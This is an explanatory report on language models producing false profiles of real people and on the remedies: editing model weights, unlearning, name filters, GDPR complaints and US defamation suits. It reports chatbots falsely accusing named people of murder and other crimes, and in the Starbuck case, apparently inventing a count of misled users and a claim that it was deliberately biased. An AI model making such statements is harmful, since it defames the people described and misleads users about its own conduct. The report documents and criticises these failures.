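A system scores badly on preservation if it rewrites everything and gains no attribution if it changes nothing. Scoring both made sense for improving a draft without losing its content, but preserving an unsupported claim is the wrong goal for reference data. RARR tended to keep claims for which it found no evidence, so it might well have left the claim about Holt's Olympic rowing in the profile.

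Stronger models don't remove the need to check the edits. In the tests by Qiu and colleagues, even the best of 14 models often failed to locate an altered fact when it worked without sources. An editing model can also "correct" something that was right, for example by replacing a person's birth year with a namesake's. Let *e* be the share of claims that are wrong before editing, *d* the share of those errors that the software fixes, and *g* the share of true claims that it spoils. In a profile of *n* claims, the average number of errors after editing is

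*n* × [*e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *g*]

The table assumes 30 claims and software that fixes 80 percent of the errors but spoils 1 percent of the true claims.

| Claims wrong before editing | Errors per profile before | Errors per profile after |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 12.6 | 2.7 |
| 3.7% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Software that corrects errors in profiles greatly improves a bad profile but makes a good one slightly worse. It stops helping once fewer than about 1.2 percent of the claims are wrong. Before using it on accurate profiles, a company should test it on profiles that people have already checked, and count the true claims it changes as well as the errors it fixes.

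### What a usable record contains

A corrected profile is hard to reuse if nobody can tell how its claims were checked, so that information should be stored with each claim. The record for two claims about Karin Holt could look like this.

| | Birth date | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Karin Holt was born on 14 March 1968 | Karin Holt is a civil engineer |
| Source | Election notice of May 2018, with a saved copy | Engineers' Institution's member list, with a saved copy |
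| As-of date | None needed | December 2026 |
| Origin | Model and version, exact prompt, date, search on or off | The same |
| Check | Checker's name, date and verdict | The same |
| Next check | Only if someone reports an error | December 2027 |

The saved copy matters because web pages change. The owner of the website that had misled ChatGPT about a congressional district later corrected the page, so someone who followed the link today wouldn't see the error. Zhu and colleagues save every page their system retrieves and link it to the claims. Saved pages can't always be shared. *Elitism in the Aisle* describes how the researchers collected and processed the Chilean biographies, because they had no licence to redistribute them. Other people can repeat the work, but they have to collect the pages again.

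If each profile records the name of the model that wrote it, the owner of the records can find every profile written by a model that turns out to confuse a certain kind of fact. Anyone who builds a test from the records can also avoid giving a model credit for repeating its own mistakes. Sun (2026), in *DataParasite Enables Scalable and Repurposable Online Data Curation*, criticises existing systems that use models to collect research data for often being opaque, and offers an open-source alternative.

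The date for the next check of a field should depend on how quickly that field changes. A birth date needs no routine check, but an elected office needs one after every election. Without scheduled checks, even carefully compiled data goes out of date. Zhu and colleagues point out that Archigos and LEAD, two widely used hand-compiled datasets on political leaders, haven't changed for a decade or more. Checking only the fields that are due takes much less work than checking every profile again.

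A collection of records also needs an account of its gaps and remaining errors. *A Dataset of the Representatives Elected in France During the Fifth Republic* (2025) lists these for each field. The dataset gives a birth date for all 904,984 people but a municipality of birth for only 0.17 percent. Most of the known errors are duplicate terms of office and incorrect term dates. The paper also distinguishes errors that have been found but not yet fixed from those that haven't been found. A single accuracy figure for the whole database would hide how much safer some fields are to use than others.

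### Wikipedia's rules

English Wikipedia has a stricter standard that covers how a text was written as well as whether it has sources. On 20 March 2026, its volunteer editors accepted a ban on using language models to generate or rewrite article content, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. An earlier rule had applied only to new articles written from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

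There are two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. Wikipedia's guidance on LLM-assisted translation requires a citation for every claim that someone is likely to challenge. An editor who saves a raw translation as a draft must immediately label it as needing review by someone skilled in both languages. A company could label its unchecked profiles the same way so that nobody mistakes them for finished records.

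Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models warns that models "can go beyond what you ask of them" and change a text so that its sources no longer support it. It also tells editors not to punish someone only because their writing resembles a model's. The text's compliance with the site's main content rules is better evidence.

Wikipedia articles about living people must meet further rules, whoever writes them. Editors must remove contentious claims that have no source or a poor one, without waiting for a discussion. They may not use court records or other public documents to support claims about a living person, and they may include a full birth date only if reliable sources have published it widely or the person evidently doesn't object. An official register can therefore be good evidence that a claim is true, but editors still may not cite it for that claim. Wikipedia's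 essay on large language models lists the risk that model-written text will "libel living people" as one reason for caution.

Under these rules, an editor can't paste in a model-written profile even if every claim in it passed a check, but they can read the sources and write the article themselves. The ban is sensible for a volunteer project, because a model writes a draft in seconds and checking it can take an hour. One editor told 404 Media that editors "were being overwhelmed" by reports about model-written text before the ban. Other publishers also rely on Wikipedia to check their own profiles, so unsupported text there could spread widely. A company that pays people to check every claim has less reason to ban the drafts, but it has just as much reason to adopt the rules on sources and living people.

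### When a lighter check is enough

Many profiles do not need a full check. A wrong graduation year matters little to someone who wants to know roughly who a speaker is before a lecture. The lecture organiser can send the profile to the speaker, who will spot most errors within a minute or two. A researcher who uses profiles to study writing style may only need to know that each one is about the right person.

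A rough calculation shows where a full check begins to pay. At the error rate OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking with browsing, a 30-claim profile contains 0.3 errors on average. If a human check costs $4, as it did in the 2023 biography test, and finds 90 percent of the errors, it costs about $15 for each error it finds:

4 / (0.3 × 0.9) = 14.8

If the average error does less than $15 of damage, the full check costs more than it saves. That average is misleading, though, because most errors are trivial and a few are very harmful. Someone whose profile falsely reports a criminal conviction can lose a job, or a concert, as Ashley MacIsaac did. The damage falls mainly on the person described, so a publisher that counts only its own losses will check too little.

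A reasonable compromise for any profile that other people will see, even in casual use, is to check whether all the facts belong to the same person, whether that person is still alive and still holds the offices mentioned, and whether every quotation and accusation has a source. The birth year, degree and minor prizes need checking only before someone uses the profile as an answer key, adds it to a dataset or prints it.

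## Can an error be removed from the model, and what can the person described demand?

A developer can stop an assistant from repeating a falsehood about someone, but nobody has a dependable way to correct the model itself. The surest method, blocking the person's name, also hides everything true about them. In the European Union, people have a legal right to correction of false information about them, though a well-known complaint has gone undecided for 20 months. In the United States, a public figure has to prove that the company knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. OpenAI has won one such case, and two against Google are still in their early stages.

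The remedy depends on where the error comes from. If an assistant copied a mistake from a web page, correcting the page may be enough. An error in the model's stored knowledge is harder to fix, because the weights don't store the false claim as a single sentence.

### Editing a stored fact

Knowledge editing changes some of a model's weights so that it answers a particular question differently, without retraining the whole model. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known method, ROME, in 2022. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave it a phrase such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the numbers representing the name, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the original values inside the network a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring values in the middle feed-forward layers had a strong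 effect, particularly at the last token of the name.

ROME treats the weights *W* of one such layer as a lookup table. The name produces a list of numbers *k*, called a key, and multiplying it by *W* gives another list, *v*, with information about that name. To install a new fact, ROME works out the list *v*\* that would make the model give the new answer for the key *k*\*, and changes the weights to

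*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)*u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*\*)

Here *u* is the key *k*\* adjusted for how keys vary in ordinary text, which limits the effect on other names. With the new weights, *k*\* produces exactly *v*\*. The output for any other key *k* changes by a fraction of the change made for *k*\*, equal to *u*ᵀ*k* / *u*ᵀ*k*\*, so the edit affects another name unless this fraction is 0.

The formula also helps explain why an edit often leaves related facts unchanged. Suppose Tom Reed succeeds the invented politician Karin Holt as mayor of Eastmere. An edit to "The mayor of Eastmere is" changes the information the model retrieves for "Eastmere". A request for Holt's profile contains her name instead, which produces a different key. The model may therefore name Reed as mayor when asked about the town, but still begin Holt's profile with "Karin Holt is the mayor of Eastmere". The developer would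 need separate edits for Holt and Reed, and perhaps more for Holt's title and length of service.

MEMIT, a successor to ROME from the same research group, spreads each change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once, but it still needs a list of them. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) reports that editing methods often failed to update related facts, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. An assistant does much the same when it fetches a current web page.

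Model editing does worse in tests closer to real use than it did in early ones. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues found that edits meant to correct models' wrong answers to ordinary questions worked 38.5 percent of the time, compared with about 96 percent in earlier reports. Many earlier tests gave the model the correct preceding words at each step of its answer, so an early mistake couldn't cause later ones. If a change of mayor needs three edits and each independently has a 38.5 percent chance of success, all three will succeed only about 6 percent of the time (0.385³).

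Yang and colleagues also made edits one after another, as a developer would have to do when the news changes. The methods failed badly after 1,000 edits, far fewer than the number of leader and coach changes that Hossain and colleagues collected for their study of outdated answers. Editing may still be useful for a few serious errors in an open model, if someone then checks the related facts. Users of ChatGPT or Gemini can't edit the weights.

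### Why deleting a claim doesn't correct it

Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain text. One method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the chosen text less likely. This takes less computation than training a new model, but Magnussen and Böhme point out that it still takes a lot, and that the developer may struggle to find all the text to be unlearned. They also cite a user study in which people misjudged how easily their data could be removed from a model.

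Unlearning does not replace an error with the correct fact. If a developer made a model unlearn 1978, the wrong birth year for Martin Monperrus, the model might leave out the year next time, but it might also give 1979.

Invented claims are also hard to remove because there may be no source text for the model to forget. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had never been accused of a crime when ChatGPT described him as a murderer, so the claim probably didn't come from a document about him. Removing the few documents that mention him would leave the model with even less information about him.

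Text removed from a model can also come back. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested the effect of rounding a model's weights to save memory, a common step before running a model on cheaper hardware. When the removal methods were designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21 percent of the supposedly removed knowledge before rounding and 83 percent after. The test used news articles and books, so the figures may differ for facts about people.

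Magnussen and Böhme judge that unlearning methods can handle some kinds of errors in personal data better than others. The last column of the table below illustrates what a correction would have to achieve.

| Kind of error | Their assessment | What a correction has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Relatively straightforward | Suppress the murder claim about Holmen |
| Location | Relatively straightforward | Remove Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace |
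| Time, if outdated | Relatively straightforward | Stop calling Nicola Sturgeon first minister |
| Time, if the model misunderstands dates | Harder | Make the model reason correctly about when things happened |
| Role | Harder | Keep Brian Hood in the bribery story, as the whistleblower |
| Relation | Harder | Keep Mark Walters' link to the foundation, as the winner of its award |
| Identity | Harder | Separate two Michael Jordans without losing facts about either |
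| Context | Harder | Keep the line about the sheriff, as part of a song |
| Inference | Harder | Prevent a conclusion that no document contains |

In the three easier cases, removing something is enough to stop the false statement. In most of the others, the model has to keep the names and events but change how it connects them. Magnussen and Böhme judged unlearning as a whole and didn't test their assessment method by method. It may be too optimistic about invented facts, since suppressing one doesn't stop the model from inventing another.

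They also suggest preventing errors during training, by penalising wrong answers about people more heavily than other mistakes or by teaching models to decline questions about people who aren't famous. Heavier penalties could make profiles of public figures more accurate. Declining questions about private individuals would have protected Holmen, but it wouldn't help public figures such as senators.

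### Blocking a name

A filter works outside the model, checking either the user's request (an input filter) or the model's answer (an output filter). It can take effect immediately and doesn't depend on how the model stores the error, so a company may choose one after a complaint, as Microsoft did for the court reporter Martin Bernklau.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names, including those of Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, whom it had falsely accused. The block stopped the accusations, but it also kept ChatGPT from telling anyone that Hood had reported the bribery scandal. A filter that looks only for a name affects everyone who shares it. ChatGPT also stopped at "David Mayer", a name that OpenAI said a tool had flagged by mistake.

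A narrower filter could block "Hood" only when "convicted" appears nearby. It would miss "Hood served 30 months in prison", and it might block a true sentence about people who were convicted after Hood came forward. A judge model that compared each answer with a list of known falsehoods would handle rewording better, but it would make the assistant slower and more expensive, and it would make mistakes of its own.

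### The right to a correction in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, and its right to rectification makes no exception for public figures. The GDPR's accuracy principle, in Article 5(1)(d), requires a company to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The principle can therefore cover a former office presented as current as well as an invented crime. Someone who gets no correction can complain to a data protection authority, which can order changes, restrict the use of the data and impose a fine.

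The privacy organisation noyb has used these rules against OpenAI at least twice. Its 2024 complaint was about a wrong date of birth. According to Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct such data and could only block certain prompts. A public figure would therefore have to accept the wrong date or lose the whole profile.

The second complaint, which noyb (2025) filed with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025, concerns Holmen. He is a private person, but his question, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", was a request for a profile. ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, and its age gap between the boys was close to the real one. These details could make the story more convincing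 to someone who knew him.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply, according to noyb. The complaint to the authority asks it to make OpenAI delete the output and "fine-tune" the model so that it gives accurate results about him. It also asks for a temporary limit on the processing of his data and suggests a fine. Fine-tuning would be risky because it can damage the information a model has stored about other people, as it did in the small models that Zucchet and colleagues trained.

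ChatGPT has since stopped producing the story, which noyb attributes to its use of web search. In the complaint, noyb accepts that search makes a repeat less likely but notes that the original conversation still exists. Search can keep the error out of new answers without changing the model, so the authority may have to decide whether that counts as a correction.

noyb also relies on OpenAI's own warning that some output may not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts". It treats this as an admission that the model can't comply with the accuracy principle. That goes further than the warning does. The regulation demands reasonable steps, and a company can take those and still make mistakes. The harder question for OpenAI is what it did after Holmen reported this particular mistake.

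No authority had ruled on the complaint one year and eight months after noyb filed it. noyb argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Irish office had no real say over the model, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission has become the lead authority, according to noyb's case page. The latest event listed there is an update of 30 June 2025.

### What a public figure must prove in the United States

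Defamation law covers false statements that damage a person's reputation. In Delaware, the person suing must show that a statement was defamatory, was about them, reached someone else who would understand its defamatory meaning, and caused injury. Public figures must also prove "actual malice", under a rule the US Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or showed reckless disregard for whether it was, which is different from ill will.

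The evidence must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not" in civil cases. If the defendant is a company, the person suing must show what the people responsible for the publication knew. This is difficult with a language model because no employee reads each profile before the user does. A warning sent to the company can help show that they knew. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, suggests that a company might meet the standard if it keeps publishing a statement after its executives and lawyers know it is false.

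### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, a radio host who talks about gun rights, sued OpenAI in 2023. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it falsely described Walters as a defendant accused of fraud and embezzlement. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial, after both sides had gathered evidence.

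The first reason was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). The judge said ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it sometimes gives inaccurate information (MLex, *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025). Walters also failed to show that the journalist had believed the summary (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination*, 2025).

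The judge also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued in effect that releasing a model known to hallucinate was enough to make the company liable. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, or liability without fault, while Georgia law requires at least negligence, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). She treated Walters as a public figure, at least on gun rights, because he had joined the public debate and could answer falsehoods on his own programme. He therefore had to prove actual malice, and he presented no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this output would probably be false.

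The ruling gives developers a strong defence against a first, unreported error, but its reasoning depends on the facts of the case. The reader was a journalist who could check the output against a document, and OpenAI had evidence of the warnings he saw. Someone who asks for a profile of a town councillor may have nothing to check it against. The ruling also implies that taking steps against hallucination rules out actual malice, according to Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. That would be too broad if it protected a company that had general safeguards but ignored a report of a specific false accusation.

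### Starbuck v. Google

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck says he did warn Google. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused Google's request to dismiss his suit. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), she assumed his allegations were true only to decide that request, and she did not find that Google had defamed him.

Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely linked him to a white supremacist in 2023, and that he complained publicly and corresponded with a Google employee. He also says that letters he sent on 31 July and 12 August 2025 reached Google's legal department. The suit is about 22 outputs that he dates to between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including false reports of sexual assault, a shooting and a criminal record. Google doesn't claim that any of them are true. (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist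 Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as being about Bard's statements, but the opinion treats those only as possible evidence of what Google knew.)

According to Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*, Google argued that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and hadn't named anyone who was misled. Starbuck's lawyer called this "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming". Adams held that Starbuck didn't need to name recipients at this stage. Starbuck had described two people who asked him about accusations they had seen, and had cited the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

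That number is poor evidence because a chatbot usually has no record of what it has told other users. It may well have made the number up, along with its alleged statement that Google had deliberately biased it against Starbuck. Adams accepted both only because a claim in a Delaware court needs to be possible at this stage, not probable. Google can challenge them once the two sides exchange evidence.

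The letters are potentially much stronger. Adams reasoned that they might have identified the same false statements and reached the people responsible, who might then have failed to act when they could have. But neither side had given her the letters, so she didn't know what they said. She distinguished the case from *Walters* because of the letters and because that ruling came after the parties had gathered evidence. Starbuck still has to prove who at Google knew what, and when.

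### Keene v. Google

James Keene, an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, sued Google over AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois allowed part of the suit to proceed in September 2026, and that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. The court treats him as a limited public figure, so he too must prove actual malice.

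Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and that it cited Wikipedia for the life sentence although its article contained no such claim. In the events behind the series, Keene went into a prison to win the confidence of Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer with a life sentence, and the summary may have attributed Hall's circumstances to Keene.

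According to the amended complaint, Keene contacted Google in May and June 2025, and Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error in its AI. The complaint also alleges that on 15 June 2026 an Overview said he had a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina, and that on 27 September another called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". If these allegations are accurate, a false description can return in new words after the person complains, and a filter for the original sentence wouldn't have caught the later ones.

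None of these allegations has been proved, and Google had not answered the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it in mid-October. The amount claimed is also unclear, because the complaint's first page puts it at no less than $2.5 million and a later passage appears to ask for $250 million.

### Do warnings protect the developer?

Developers argue that they tell users about the risk. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* in the Walters case, OpenAI wrote that it had been "consistently open" about its technology's limitations. According to the legal news service Mealey's (2026), Google argued in the Keene case that ordinary users wouldn't take AI Overviews as statements of fact because of the accompanying disclaimers. noyb, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, answers that a "tiny disclaimer" isn't enough and that companies can't spread false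 information and then add that it may be untrue.

The courts haven't settled how much warnings about errors count. OpenAI's warnings helped it in *Walters*. In *Starbuck*, Adams declined to consider Google's because she had no evidence of their wording, how prominent they were or whether people who looked up Starbuck saw them. In *Keene*, the court treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact.

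In 2026, the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop making false claims about two local publishers in AI Overviews, which had wrongly connected them with scams (UTS, 2026). The court held Google directly responsible and found the disclaimer insufficient. Security Management reports that it also denied the AI's statements the protection given to human speech. The order is preliminary, Google said it would appeal, and the claimants were companies, so the case doesn't settle what a politician could demand over a false profile. But it shows that a European court may give a disclaimer less weight than the Georgia court did.

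A general warning that a profile may contain errors is a better defence for an error nobody has reported than for one the company knows about. It doesn't show readers which claim is wrong, so it can't replace a correction. Technical impossibility is also a limited defence, because even if the company can't correct the model's weights, it can filter the output, add a verified page to the model's input or stop offering a summary about that person until it has a better one.

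Someone who reports an error should do so in writing, quote each false statement, give the product, prompt and date, include evidence of the truth, and keep a copy. A general complaint that a chatbot is spreading lies gives the company little to correct and may not show that it knew about the statements that matter. The person should also try the prompt again later in several wordings, since a corrected answer to one wording doesn't show that the error is gone.
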